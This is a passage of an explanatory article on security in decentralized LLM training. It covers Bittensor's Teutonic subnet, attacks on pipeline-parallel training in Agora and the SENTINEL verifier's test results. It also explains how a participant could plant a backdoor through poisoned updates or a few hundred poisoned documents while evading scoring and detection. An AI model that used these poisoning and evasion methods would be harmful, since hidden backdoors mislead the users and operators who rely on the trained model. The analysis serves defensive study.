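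When Covenant AI left Bittensor, its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off the team's rewards and controlling a supposedly decentralized network, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Steeves, who also co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, denied being able to suspend rewards. TAO Daily's *teutonic sn3 is cooking a 24b looped transformer* reports that four days after the exit, the part of the network that had trained Covenant-72B had been rebuilt under the name Teutonic.

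Teutonic has participants train complete models instead of averaging their updates, and a challenger replaces the current best model only if its loss is lower by a statistically clear margin. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that challengers won 203 of 2,163 such contests in 70 days. The resulting model has 8.6 billion parameters and scores 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Its training data is undisclosed, so benchmark questions may have been in it.

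This method stops a bad participant from spoiling somebody else's update. But everyone then starts from the winner's weights, so later models could inherit any backdoor in those weights.

### When the model is split across machines

Home GPUs usually can't hold a full copy of a large model. Agora divided its model into seven stages, each containing some of the layers, and gave several machines a copy of each stage. A batch of text passes through one machine per stage, and the gradients then travel back along the same route.

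If a machine in stage three sends false activations, the honest machine in stage four computes its gradient correctly, but from false inputs. When stage four's machines average their weights, a robust rule is meant to filter out dishonest machines in that stage, but the dishonest one is in stage three. The error can also grow as it passes through later layers, so an honest machine further on may appear to be the source.

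In Agora, only the operator's machines compute the averages. This stops a contributor from disrupting the averaging by leaving halfway through, but it doesn't correct false activations.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026), from Agora's developer, Pluralis Research, puts trusted verifiers between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it. It measures each new message's distance from that average in four ways and flags unusually large differences. The system bans a worker after five violations, or immediately after an extreme one. After finding a bad message, the verifiers ignore the anomalies it causes further along.

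The main tests used a model of 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Lower loss is better.

| Attack | Final loss, no defence | Final loss, SENTINEL | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Sending zeros as activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Sending activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Sending gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
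| Reversing the sign of every gradient value | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Reversing 1% of the signs at random | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

The attacks that SENTINEL misses do far less damage than the others, and Dolatabadi and colleagues emphasize that this damage is small. But it isn't negligible. After only 5,000 training steps, the model's loss is 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means the number of plausible next tokens it is choosing among is about 19% higher.

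SENTINEL also caught attackers that knew how it worked and imitated its running averages. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model and a mixture of attacks, it caught only 69% of the attackers, though the final loss was just 0.05 higher than without an attack. In another test, with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of the eight workers it flagged were honest.

The system assumes that verifiers are trusted, that honest workers run the first and last layers, and that everyone is honest for an initial period of training (1,000 steps in the tests). Most of the workers in every stage must also be honest, which is harder to guarantee than an honest majority overall. For example, if each machine has a 25% chance of being malicious, then with seven stages of eight machines, roughly Agora's size, there is a 57% chance that at least one stage has no honest majority. Agora also sends newcomers to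 whichever stage is short of machines, so an attacker might be able to time its arrivals to place several machines in the same stage.

### Sabotage and hidden backdoors

SENTINEL's tests covered only sabotage, meaning attacks intended to disrupt learning. Sabotage shows up in the loss, so the organizer can see that something is wrong, return to an earlier checkpoint and remove suspects. A backdoor gives no such warning, because test scores stay normal unless the input contains the trigger phrase.

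Plain averaging makes backdoors easy to plant. An attacker trains a backdoored copy of the model, then uses the earlier formula to make the average equal that copy. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018. Limits on the size of each update block this one-step attack, but an attacker can still plant the backdoor gradually.

Planting a backdoor may not take much poisoned text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. One Covenant-72B participant processed 5,760 passages in each round, so 250 would be about 4% of one round's work. A larger model or a more complex backdoor might need more, and later training could weaken the backdoor.

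Gauntlet's score would probably not reveal a backdoor. The attacker would train honestly on most of its assigned text, so its update would still lower the loss and pass the copying test, and the validator's text wouldn't contain the trigger. Benchmarks probably wouldn't contain it either, so Covenant-72B's good scores are no evidence that it is free of backdoors.

Robust averaging and momentum limit how strongly a few attackers can push the model in one direction, which should make a backdoor harder to plant. They don't rule it out, because the honest workers' data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly correct the model's response to the trigger. SENTINEL guarantees that undetected tampering moves the finished model only slightly away from a good solution, but a slightly different model can still contain a backdoor. SENTINEL also doesn't check the weights that machines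 send for averaging.

Recomputation, as in Verde or Gorbunov and colleagues' random checks, addresses backdoors more directly because it exposes added training examples regardless of their purpose. It doesn't help if the official dataset is already poisoned. Gauntlet can't use such a check and still let participants improve on the standard training program.

Banning a worker doesn't undo its earlier updates, so a cautious organizer would also have to return to a checkpoint from before the first suspect update and repeat all training since then. At Covenant-72B's pace, repeating 1,000 rounds would take about 15 days.
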